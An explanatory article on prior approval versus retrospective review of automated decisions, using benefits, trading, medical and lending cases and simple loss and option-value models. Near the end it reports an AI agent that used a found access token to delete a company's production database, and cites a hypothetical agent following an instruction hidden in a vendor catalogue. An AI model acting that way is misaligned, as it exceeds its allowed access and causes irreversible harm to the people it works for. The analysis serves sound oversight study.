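# Retrospective Review and Prior Approval in the Oversight of Automated Decisions

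## What are prior approval and retrospective review?

Prior approval and retrospective review are two ways for people to oversee automated decisions. Software makes an automated decision by applying rules or a statistical model to the facts it holds about a case, for example to decide whether to stop a benefit or refuse to pay for an operation. Under prior approval, a person must approve the decision before it takes effect. Under retrospective review, a person examines the decision after it takes effect and may reverse it. Both are used by public agencies, insurers, hospitals and companies that run AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions in other software. The choice between the two determines who bears the consequences of a mistake until somebody notices it, and how much work and delay an organisation will accept to prevent one.

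### One decision from start to finish

Job seekers in Australia receive income support on condition that they apply for jobs and attend appointments. Someone who persistently fails to do so loses one week's payment, then two weeks', and at the next failure can have the payment cancelled. Until April 2022, the law required an official to cancel it unless the person had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so that the official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, but nobody changed the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that officials still decided only whether the excuse was good enough. As soon as an official recorded that it was not, the computer system cancelled the payment.

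The timeline of such a cancellation has four points: decision, effect, detection and correction. Here the decision took effect immediately. Each person lost four weeks of income support and had to reapply, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Detection came in September 2023, when outside lawyers advising the employment department on a separate issue raised the problem. Correction began in July 2024, when the department paused these cancellations. By 1 December 2025, the authorities had repaid 604 of the 964 people whose payments the system had unlawfully cancelled.

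The detection delay is the time between a wrong decision taking effect and someone recognising that it is wrong. It was about seventeen months for a person who lost the payment in April 2022. People who lost theirs in the spring of 2024 suffered from slow correction instead, because the department had by then known of the risk for months and had held draft legal advice since March. The cancellations were unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion, though an official who had exercised it might still have cancelled some of the payments.

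### Where each check falls on the timeline

Prior approval takes place after a decision is made and before it takes effect. In the Australian case, an official would have looked at the proposed cancellation, weighed the person's circumstances, and then approved or stopped it. Just before that point, an official did rule on the excuse in every case, but this was not prior approval of the cancellation, because the approver has to judge the decision that takes effect.

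A waiting period also comes before the decision takes effect. The organisation announces the decision and lets a fixed time pass before acting on it. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), adopted one after problems with child benefit checks, which the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes. HMRC had matched its list of claimants against airline passenger data to find families who might have moved abroad. Between August and October 2025 it opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants, suspended their payments at once, and then asked for proof of residence. HMRC told the auditors that staff made each suspension decision by hand, so only the matching was automated. Since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to supply the proof before suspending payments. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman has recommended a similar wait before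 automatic suspensions, ideally giving people five days to respond.

A month's grace costs money because HMRC keeps paying people who have left the country. According to the auditors' figures, HMRC found 38% of the 23,794 claims, about 9,000, to be fraudulent or incorrect. Child benefit for a first child is £27.05 a week at the 2026–27 rate, so paying that group for one more month would have cost roughly £1 million if each family had one child. HMRC put its gross savings from the same enquiries at £60 million. The extra month would also have given some 14,000 eligible claimants a chance to respond before their payments stopped. However, a waiting period does not guarantee a check, because if the claimant does not respond, the decision can take effect without anyone having examined it.

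An appeal is retrospective review that starts only when the affected person, or someone acting for them, asks for it. Some appeals have suspensive effect, meaning that nobody enforces the decision while the appeal is pending. If a claimant appeals a decision to stop a payment, for example, suspensive effect keeps the payment going in the meantime. Without it, the claimant goes without the payment until the appeal succeeds, even if they appeal on the day the notice arrives. A suspensive appeal is harder to classify because it follows the decision but can come before most of the harm. It still belongs with appeals because the decision stands if the affected person does nothing.

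In own-initiative review, the organisation or an outside auditor examines decisions that have already taken effect, often a random sample, without waiting for a complaint. The Australian agencies had checks of this kind. One check tested whether legislation supported the decisions, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it unlikely to have exposed the unlawful cancellations, because the staff running it also assumed that the automation matched the law.

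### When the check happens and who starts it

Discussions of oversight often confuse when a review happens with whether someone must request it. *Human review* tends to mean an appeal, and *Human Review of Automated Decision*, a discussion of systems that use data about people's mental health, describes it as a step after the fact that people should be able to request. But a check can take place with or without a request, whether it comes before or after the decision.

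| Form of check | When a person examines the decision | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before it takes effect | The organisation |
| Objection during a waiting period | Before it takes effect | The affected person |
| Appeal with suspensive effect | After the decision, before enforcement | The affected person |
| Appeal without suspensive effect | After it takes effect | The affected person |
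| Own-initiative review | After it takes effect | The organisation or an outside auditor |

The distinction matters when a check fails. If few people appeal because they do not understand the letter, the fault is in the trigger. Switching to a waiting period would not fix it, because the same people would have to respond to a similar letter. Random sampling might help, although it happens as late as an appeal.

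In HMRC's use of payroll records, by contrast, the timing of the check changed but the trigger did not, since HMRC started it both times. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records for signs of continuing employment in Britain before opening an enquiry. This removed 12% of the matches, and those families kept receiving their payments. For the wider rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff available, judged the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. After calls from claimants mounted in October, it trained the new staff to run a simplified version on payments it had already suspended. This had led HMRC to reinstate 5,327 payments by mid-November 2025. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long reinstatement took on average.

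### Kinds of error and kinds of harm

A false positive is a case where the system finds something that is not there, such as when the data match marks a family living in Belfast as having emigrated. A false negative is a case the system misses, such as a family that has emigrated but still receives payments. HMRC confirmed 59% of the suspended claims as eligible, which suggests many false positives. That figure may be somewhat too high, because HMRC had begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents, and the auditors thought this had probably lowered the standard of proof. False negatives can last for years, because after a claim for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child is sixteen, and a family receiving money in error has little reason to complain.

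A systematic error is one that a rule, model or data fault repeats in every case of a certain kind. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) describes a 2026 example from New Zealand. A new law required yearly reviews of certain benefits, and the Winter Energy Payment was missing from the list of payments exempt from suspension. The winter payment could therefore stop when the ministry reviewed someone's entitlement to a different benefit, and thousands of pensioners and veterans missed out. The Belfast family's case is another example, because anyone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and over the land border had a departure but no return in the airline data.

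An idiosyncratic error is specific to one case. If an airline attaches a passenger's journey to the wrong person's record, one claimant comes under suspicion, and nothing in that claimant's file helps a reviewer assess the next one. Both systematic and idiosyncratic errors can produce false positives or false negatives.

Irreversible harm is harm that reversing the decision does not undo. If a tenant misses the rent because an agency stopped their benefit, and is then evicted, restoring the benefit does not get the flat back. Money can still repair some irreversible harm. For example, the agency could refund a bank charge caused by the missed payment.

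Harm is non-compensable when money cannot make up for it, as with a death, or when the person harmed cannot in practice obtain a payment. HMRC offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people. HMRC cited the low total as a sign of how claimants had fared, but it could equally reflect how few of them applied or could produce the evidence. The published figures are not enough to tell which. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised a repayment scheme that required job seekers to find old records to support further claims for losses the agencies had caused.

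### Prior authorization and "the loop"

Prior approval is different from *prior authorization*, the term health insurers use for deciding, before treatment, whether they will pay for it. When software makes that decision, someone may need to oversee it, and the oversight can take either form. A doctor employed by the insurer can examine a refusal before it goes out, or a reviewer can examine it after the patient appeals. A refusal issued before treatment may therefore have had no human check.

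Writers on automation also speak of a person being in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop approves each case, which is prior approval. A person on the loop watches the system at work and can intervene without approving each case, though how fast the system acts determines whether they can intervene in time. When people are out of the loop, the system runs with no one approving cases or watching it work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents span the whole range, from those that need confirmation for every action to those that complete long chains of actions alone. These terms describe people's role while the system is running, so retrospective review can be combined with any of them. For example, an agency can take people out of the loop entirely and still audit a sample of the results every month.

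A person's presence also doesn't determine which of the three applies. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Australian aged-care assessors cannot change the results of the digital tool they work with, even when they judge an outcome clinically inappropriate. They take part in the assessment but cannot approve or refuse its result. The government expects to introduce a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

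### The case for each

Those who favour prior approval argue that it can stop an error before it causes harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind, because an operator can still review the system's behaviour and step in before an output takes effect. On this view, a later remedy is second best even when it works, because the person has lived with the error in the meantime. Prior approval also doesn't depend on the affected person doing anything. Of the Australians whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, 24% had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness or mental illness, and a safeguard that depends on a well-argued appeal suits them poorly. Who bears the risk of error is also a question of fairness. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought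 that the department, by letting cancellations continue while it waited for legal advice, had passed the risk to job seekers when it could have carried the risk itself. These arguments assume that the approver examines the case and catches the error, which approvers often fail to do. In some settings, the law requires the check however few errors it catches.

Supporters of later review reply that most of the effort of approval goes into decisions that were already right. A reviewer who works afterwards can check a sample, or only the disputed cases, and everyone else gets an answer without delay. Saving staff time is often the reason for automating. According to the explanatory note to New Zealand's bill, automated decision-making would free frontline staff. Delay can also harm people waiting for money or treatment, and delaying a refusal may cost public money. HMRC defended immediate suspension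 on the ground that most of the claimants it investigated in the pilot were ineligible. That argument depends on the system's accuracy. On the National Audit Office's comparable count, the ineligible share fell from 54% of matches in the pilot to 38% in the rollout, and by then immediate suspension was affecting more eligible families than ineligible ones.

A later reviewer may also know more. An employer's payroll return for the relevant month may not exist on the day of the decision, and some patterns appear only after many decisions have taken effect. The pilot had not revealed the trouble with Northern Ireland. HMRC noticed it from the volume of telephone calls, which rose from 4% of open enquiries in the week of 15 September 2025 to 13% two weeks later. An approver looking at a single file in August could not have had that information. However, testing the travel data against known journeys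 might have exposed the gap at the land border without suspending anyone.

Government auditors debated whether to check decisions in advance or afterwards long before software made any of them. INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (2019), which the international organisation of national audit offices first adopted in 1977, says that audit before the fact can prevent damage but creates too much work and blurs responsibility. If an auditor has approved a payment, for example, the official who proposed it can point to the auditor's signature. Audit after the fact keeps the official answerable, and it may lead to compensation and prevent the same breach from recurring. Under the declaration, whether an audit office checks spending in advance depends on its country's circumstances, but later audit is an indispensable task for every office, including those that also check beforehand.

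## How does the time taken to find an error change the comparison?

Under later review, people live with a wrong decision until someone finds and corrects it. Prior approval avoids some of that harm but adds a burden to every decision, including the correct ones. A simple model shows how the speed and thoroughness of later review affect the choice between them.

### A model of the loss

Suppose an agency uses software to decide whether to stop people's benefits, and a share *e* of the decisions are wrong. If the agency relies on later review alone, reviewers find a share *q* of the errors, and each error they miss is never corrected and causes harm *H*.

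The errors that reviewers find also cause harm. Some of it, *F*, is harm that correction cannot repay, such as the cost of moving house after an eviction. The rest builds up at a rate of *h* per day for the *D* days until correction. *D* includes both the detection delay and the time the agency then takes to act, which in Australia's unlawful cancellations was many months. An error found later therefore costs *F* + *hD*, and the average loss per decision is:

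e[(1 − q)H + q(F + hD)]

If the agency relies on prior approval alone, the approver catches a share *c* of the errors before they take effect, and each of the others costs *H*. Approval also costs *w* per decision, which covers staff time and the harm of making everyone wait. The average loss is then *w* + *e*(1 − *c*)*H*. Approval is better when this is the smaller loss, which simplifies to:

w < e[(c − q)H + q(F + hD)]

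The term (*c* − *q*)*H* reflects which check finds more errors. The other term is the harm people suffer before later review corrects an error. The inequality leaves out the cost of later review. Including it would make approval look somewhat better. The inequality also applies only while *F* + *hD* is less than *H*, because correcting an error late should not do more harm than leaving it uncorrected.

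### Two invented cases

The figures in this table are invented. In both cases, 5% of decisions are wrong, an uncorrected error costs £2,000, correction cannot recover £300 of that, each day of waiting costs £5, and an approver catches half the errors.

| Average loss per decision | Review finds 10% of errors, after 100 days | Review finds 90% of errors, after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Errors never found | £90.00 | £10.00 |
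| Errors found later | £4.00 | £15.75 |
| Total with later review alone | £94.00 | £25.75 |
| Total with approval alone, before its cost | £50.00 | £50.00 |
| Most that approval is worth | £44.00 | Nothing: it loses by £24.25 even if free |

In the first case, approval is worth up to £44 per decision, mainly because later review misses so many errors. Faster review would barely lower this figure. If review took 10 days instead of 100 but still found only 10% of errors, approval would be worth £41.75.

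In the second case, later review finds 90% of errors and saves £1,650 of the £2,000 at stake in each one it finds. The approver catches only half of the errors but saves the full £2,000 on each. Speed matters more here because it affects many more corrections. If the review took longer than about 118 days, prior approval at no cost would become the better choice.

### When one fault affects many people

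The number of people a faulty system affects equals the number of decisions the fault affects each day multiplied by the number of days until someone stops the system. A system that makes ten wrong decisions a day affects 300 people in 30 days and 600 in 60.

The total harm can grow faster than the number of people affected. If the agency corrects every case on the day it stops the system, the average person has waited half the period. The 300 people have then lived with the error for a combined 4,500 days and the 600 people for 18,000, so doubling the delay quadruples the total wait. Michigan's automated findings of unemployment fraud continued for 22 months.

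AI agents can also repeat an error until someone checks their work. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that follows an instruction hidden in a vendor's catalogue and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. In their cost model, the harm from each unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed, because errors feed into later actions. Suppose a review costs £100 and an unreviewed action would cause £80 of expected harm on its own. If errors did not spread, reviewing nothing would be cheapest. At their illustrative rate of spread, reviewing nothing costs £200 per action, and the cheapest policy is to review about 92% of actions. They acknowledge that nobody has estimated these parameters in practice.

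### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order to which Knight agreed without admitting or denying the findings. A technician installing new trading software had missed one of eight servers. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated it. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that the old code used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the code. When 212 customer orders reached the server, it kept sending trades to the market after it had filled them. This produced 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

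Senior staff noticed unusually large holdings building up as soon as the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, sent no alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too. Each minute cost about $10 million, so the time taken to stop the problem after noticing it mattered more than the time taken to notice it.

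From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails referring to the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

No person could have approved 4 million trades individually, but the SEC thought a second technician could have prevented the failure by checking the installation. This check would have been prior approval of a software change, done once before any trades. Automatic limits could also have stopped the trading without waiting for a person, and the SEC's rules already required such controls. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under those rules.

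### Late and missing outcomes

Knight's losses became visible quickly because the market reported each trade. A lender may wait years to learn that a borrower cannot repay. If it refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives bail as another example, since a court that detains a defendant cannot observe how the defendant would have behaved if released.

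*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing outcomes that exist but are hidden from those that never occur. If software wrongly clears a patient's scan, the disease is still there and another test can find it. But when a lender refuses an applicant, no test can show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

A lender discovers that it wrongly approved a loan when the borrower eventually defaults, but its results never show that it wrongly refused one. It therefore sees evidence for being stricter and none for being more lenient. Accuracy tests have the same weakness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers misrepresented how accurate lending software was for all applicants. Retraining the software on accepted applicants doesn't fix this because, as *Performative Prediction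 with Selective Labels* (2026) explains, the software's own cut-off determines whose outcomes the lender sees.

A reviewer can still compare a refusal with the rules and the evidence in the file, but an approver could have done so earlier. So a reviewer of a refusal often knows no more than an approver would have.

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing evidence. If a strict and a lenient loan officer handle similar applicants, the lenient officer's results show whether some of the people the strict officer refuses would have repaid their loans. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* uses such differences to estimate how often a prediction rule would be wrong. Replacing both officers with one automated rule removes this evidence, because the rule treats similar applicants alike.

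### Statistical alarms

Where outcomes do arrive, a statistical alarm can shorten the delay. One common method is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which updates a running score after every case instead of waiting for a monthly or yearly total. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, describe a version for deaths after surgery. The score after each patient is:

new score = max(0, old score + points for this patient)

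Each death adds points to the score, and each survival subtracts points. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good results does not hide a later deterioration. The points depend on the patient's expected risk and the size of change the hospital wants to detect. If the expected death rate is 5% and the hospital is watching for a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds 0.64 and a survival subtracts 0.05. With the alarm limit at 2.9, five deaths in a row would trigger the alarm.

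At that limit, a surgeon whose results are exactly as expected triggers a false alarm about once every 1,300 patients. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer, but more patients die before a real problem triggers the alarm. A change takes especially long to detect when the outcome is rare. In one of Steiner and Woodall's simulations, the death rate was 2% instead of the expected 1%, and after 200 patients only 32% of the charts were above the limit. A doubled rate means about four deaths in 200 patients instead of two, a difference that can easily arise by chance.

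Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested whether a CUSUM chart could detect, in synthetic patient data, when a medical model's error rates began to differ more between groups of patients. At one alarm threshold, the chart raised 27 false alarms and missed eight real shifts. Both kinds of failure depended far more on the simulated population than on the disease. A threshold tuned on one population did not work reliably on another, so an organisation cannot rely on a setting copied from elsewhere. A detector's speed also means little without its false-alarm rate. For this reason, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which uses CUSUM to spot where a language model starts making things up, compares detectors at the same false-alarm rate.

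After a monitoring system raises an alarm, people can take months to act on it. Imperial College London monitors deaths in English hospitals with a CUSUM system, and Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, studied the 860 alerts the system generated between 2007 and 2016. A median of 15 weeks passed between the score crossing the alert limit and a letter reaching the hospital's managers. In a sample from 2011 to 2013, the regulator's cases then stayed open for a median of 23 weeks. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of the alerts that the regulator pursued, and in 25% they thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Half involved problems with how staff had recorded cases, so some alerts may have been due more to recording problems than to poor care.

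Wrongful refusals produce no outcomes to count on a chart. An agency could instead monitor complaints or telephone calls, such as the surge that alerted HMRC to its problem with Northern Ireland, but this depends on people contacting the agency.

### Regulation before harm and liability after it

Economists have studied a similar choice between regulating dangerous activities in advance and making people pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability gives people a reason to take care in advance, whereas a later review may correct a decision without costing the organisation anything.

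Shavell (1983) formalized the argument in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A firm facing liability weighs the cost of precautions against what it expects to pay, which is the chance of an accident times the chance of a lawsuit times the smaller of the harm and the firm's total assets. If victims rarely sue or the firm has little money, it takes too little care. A regulator can avoid this by requiring precautions, but because it doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, it sets one standard that is too strict for safer firms and too lenient for more dangerous ones.

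His numerical example has firms whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best single standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on precautions. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone works better than regulation alone. If firms have $60,000 and victims sue half the time, regulation works better. In the first case, the best policy is to use both and lower the standard to $70, because the threat of liability leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. In the second case, adding liability to regulation has no benefit.

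Later work gave further reasons for using both. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, noted that economists had generally treated liability and regulation as substitutes. They showed that uncertainty makes it inefficient to rely only on liability for negligence, and that regulation can correct this. For example, a firm that can't predict how much care a court will require may take too much or too little. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion for cases where victims receive only partial compensation, as with death or serious injury.

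The loss model also applies when both checks are used together. In the second invented case, approval was worth nothing as a replacement for later review, but adding it to later review would be worth up to about £13 per decision if reviewers still found 90% of the errors the approver missed.

### Do Shavell's conditions hold for automated decisions?

Liability works best when those creating a risk understand it better than a regulator does. For automated systems, it is often doubtful that they do. Australia's employment department did not know that its software was cancelling payments unlawfully, and Knight did not know that one server still had the old code. An outside regulator may know even less. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that many harms from AI emerge only in use, so governments should give more attention to responses after harm occurs. However, an error that nobody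 could predict may also go unnoticed for a long time. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that scholars who favour regulating AI in advance point to such latent harms.

A national tax authority can compensate the people its system wrongs, but a small software company may not be able to. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this problem among companies that offer legal services through AI, many of which are young and have limited funds. Compulsory insurance could help by ensuring that someone can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers this approach for developers of the most advanced AI.

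Shavell thought liability weak where those responsible may escape a claim because the harm appears late, is hard to trace, or is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. Many automated decisions fit this description. A person may not know that software made the decision, and losing a few weeks of benefits rarely justifies a lawsuit. Claims against AI companies can be harder still. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* notes that many of these companies limit their liability in their terms of service, and that proving fault in an opaque system requires expensive expertise.

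Even an organisation that bears the full cost of its errors may fail to prevent them. Knight lost its own money and had a strong financial reason to check the server. It had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake, but it fixed only that system and did not reconsider its controls more broadly.

The cost advantage of acting after harm is more likely to hold. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators usually check compliance whether or not harm occurs, whereas courts consider negligence only after it does. Approving every automated decision has the same disadvantage as regulation, because the organisation pays for each check even when the decision is right. Approving a rule or a software update costs far less per decision, since one check covers all the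 decisions that follow.

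## Which harms can a later correction not undo?

In the loss model, *F* stood for the harm that remains after an organisation corrects its mistake. *F* depends mainly on what the person lost. Money is the easiest thing to give back, but many automated decisions also affect someone's liberty, health or privacy.

### What a reversal restores

| Kind of harm | What reversal restores | What remains |
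|---|---|---|
| Money withheld or wrongly collected | The sum, perhaps with interest | The cost of having gone without it |
| Losses that follow from the first | The original payment | The eviction, bankruptcy or missed loan |
| Lost time | Freedom or treatment from now on | The days in custody, or the illness that got worse |
| Death or injury | Nothing after a death | The death, or whatever injury treatment cannot heal |
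| Disclosure of private data | Control over future access | Whatever others have already read or copied |

Repayment can still leave someone worse off. If an agency wrongly withholds £500 and repays it 17 months later with simple interest at 5% a year, the interest comes to about £35. A claimant who had borrowed the £500 on a credit card at 30% would have paid about £213 in interest, leaving them about £177 short.

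An initial loss can lead to larger ones. Michigan's automated fraud findings led to evictions and bankruptcies, and Dutch authorities took children into care from some of the families affected by the childcare benefits scandal. A lender can delete a mistaken default from a credit record, but the person may already have missed out on a mortgage because of it. The size of these losses depends heavily on the person's circumstances. Four weeks without income support may make little difference to someone with savings, while someone else may lose their flat, and the agency may have no data to tell them apart.

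Lost time is harder to restore. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shop's security footage. They held him for about 30 hours. The city paid him $300,000 in a 2024 settlement, but the money could not give him back that time. Before the arrest, a security contractor had checked the match by picking Williams out of a set of photographs, but the contractor had seen the theft only on the footage.

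Harm from a delay in medical care can also remain after the correction. American hospitals long used a formula that estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for others with the same blood test result, which could delay their entry to the transplant waiting list. From 2023, hospitals had to recalculate these patients' waiting times, and more than 14,000 people were credited with additional time, about two years on average. The credit moved them up the list, but it could not undo time on dialysis, and it came too late for anyone who had died waiting.

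A later correction cannot undo a death. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

Disclosure also can't be undone, because nobody can take back what others have learned. When Google launched its social network Buzz in 2010, the software chose contacts for Gmail users from the people they wrote to most, and could show the list publicly by default. Google changed the feature within days, but some users' contacts had already been made public.

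### When compensation fails

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes losses such as the extinction of a species as different in kind from a loss of money, but not infinitely bad. The same applies to a death or a month in prison. Neither has an obvious price, and money awarded by a court does not replace what was lost. An organisation must still decide how much to spend on preventing such losses, because treating them as infinitely bad would rule out most medicine and all road traffic.

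The law may also limit what a victim can recover. From 1975 until the end of 2022, for example, California capped damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases at $250,000, however serious the injury.

An insolvent defendant cannot pay full compensation, whatever the court decides. Sidak (2017), in *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, argues that bankruptcy law already exists to deal with this problem, but bankruptcy only divides what is left. If a company owes its victims £10 million and has £2 million, they receive at most 20p in the pound. A loss that a bank transfer could have reversed then can no longer be fully compensated.

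Sidak also argues that economists can generally estimate losses in business disputes with reasonable confidence. Unlike a company, which has sales records from before and after the harm, a family that borrowed from relatives when its benefit stopped may have no records.

Finally, an organisation may know that it has harmed people without knowing which ones. If tests show that hiring software wrongly rejects 5% of applicants, the employer still can't tell which of last year's 2,000 applicants would otherwise have got the job. It could invite all of them to apply again, but it wouldn't know whom to pay for a year's lost wages.

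### The legal test of irreparable harm

American courts can issue a preliminary injunction, which orders someone to stop an activity before a trial has settled whether it is lawful. Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) summarises the test. The person asking for the injunction must be likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without it. The balance of hardship must also favour that person, and the injunction must be in the public interest.

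In that case, environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training because of the harm to whales and other sea mammals. The lower courts had held that a possibility of irreparable harm could justify restrictions if the groups had a strong case. The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) called this standard too lenient and required such harm to be likely. It also found that the Navy's need to train against enemy submarines plainly outweighed the groups' interests, and it lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged.

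The test gives some support to prior approval, since judges accept that awarding money later is sometimes not enough. It does not support holding every automated decision that might do irreversible harm. An agency following the same reasoning would need evidence that such harm was likely, and would have to weigh it against the drawbacks of delaying the decision. The comparison with courts is also limited, because a judge hears both sides argue about one dispute, whereas an official approving hundreds of decisions may see only the file.

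Irreparable harm also differs slightly from irreversible harm. As Sunstein (2017) explains in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, it includes losses that someone can partly repair but not well enough. In practice it is closer to non-compensable harm, because American courts usually ask whether money would be an adequate remedy.

Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, says an early order can protect the court's choice of remedies at the end of the case, preview its final decision, or speed that decision up. These uses differ in how much damage a wrong prediction about the case does. The distinction is also useful for automated decisions. An agency has to predict that a claimant is ineligible to stop a benefit early, but it can keep a copy of a file for a month without knowing whether deleting the file was right.

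### The value of keeping an option open

Legal scholars have used an idea from economics to explain why this kind of protection matters. Brooks (2023) argues that a court should consider which options its first decision leaves open, because it will reconsider that decision later. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which studied choices such as whether to develop a piece of land. Once the land is built on, the choice is gone, but an owner who waits can still build later and may know more by then.

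*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a simple two-period version. The same calculation works for deleting data. Suppose a company's software proposes to delete some old customer records. There is a 90% chance that nobody will need them, in which case deletion saves £100, and a 10% chance that the company will need them, in which case deletion costs £800. Both amounts are relative to keeping the records.

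On average, deletion is worth £10 (£90 minus £80), so a company that had to make a final choice today would delete. But if the company will know in a month whether it needs the records, it can wait and delete only those it doesn't need. The average is then £90. The £80 difference is the option value:

option value = E[max(*K*, *D*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*D*])

Here *K* is the value of keeping the records, *D* is the value of deleting them, and E means the average over what might happen. In the first term the company chooses after learning the facts, and in the second it chooses knowing only the averages. The difference cannot be negative, because a company that learns more can still make the choice it would have made without the new information. The result does not depend on the company disliking risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

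Waiting is right only if its option value exceeds its cost. With an option value of £80, waiting is £60 better than deleting now if a month's wait costs £20, but the company should delete now if the wait costs £100. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning for someone who waits (here £80) from the net value of waiting (£60 in the first case). Fisher had treated the two as equivalent.

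Waiting also loses this value if it brings no new information, so the OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. The benefit of prior approval therefore comes from what the approver finds out, and an approver who signs everything only adds delay. If an approver spots half of the records the company will need and never blocks a harmless deletion, the average result rises from £10 to £50, so the check is worth up to £40.

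In this example, the company is harmed by both delay and mistakes. A benefits agency pays for delay, but the claimant suffers most of the harm from a wrong decision. If the agency considers only its own costs, it will act too soon.

### AI agents that delete, pay and send

AI agents can take many actions that are hard to reverse. A recipient can't unread an email, and a payment may be impossible to recover once the recipient has withdrawn the money. Nannini and colleagues argue that later review alone is not enough for such actions if their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They recommend confirmation before high-impact actions, a way to undo them where possible, and limits that the organisation can adjust. The limits need to be outside the model, because training may have taught an agent to get around instructions.

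Whether a deletion can be undone can depend on the surrounding system, as an incident in April 2026 shows. PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses, kept its live database with a hosting company called Railway. An agent working on an unrelated problem decided to delete the storage volume that held the data. According to Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send the command directly to Railway. The token gave access to the whole account. Someone deleting the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to cancel, but the direct command took effect at once.

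An AI agent deleted PocketOS's entire database in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The latest backup PocketOS could find was three months old, so it began rebuilding its records from payments, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, after first indicating that it could not. Railway had kept separate off-site disaster backups, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

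Backups made the loss of data reversible, but PocketOS could not restore them on its own and spent more than 30 hours without its records. Other customers might not have recovered their data. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that a deletion made by direct command was immediate and permanent. Whether a loss can be reversed can depend on how hard the provider tries.

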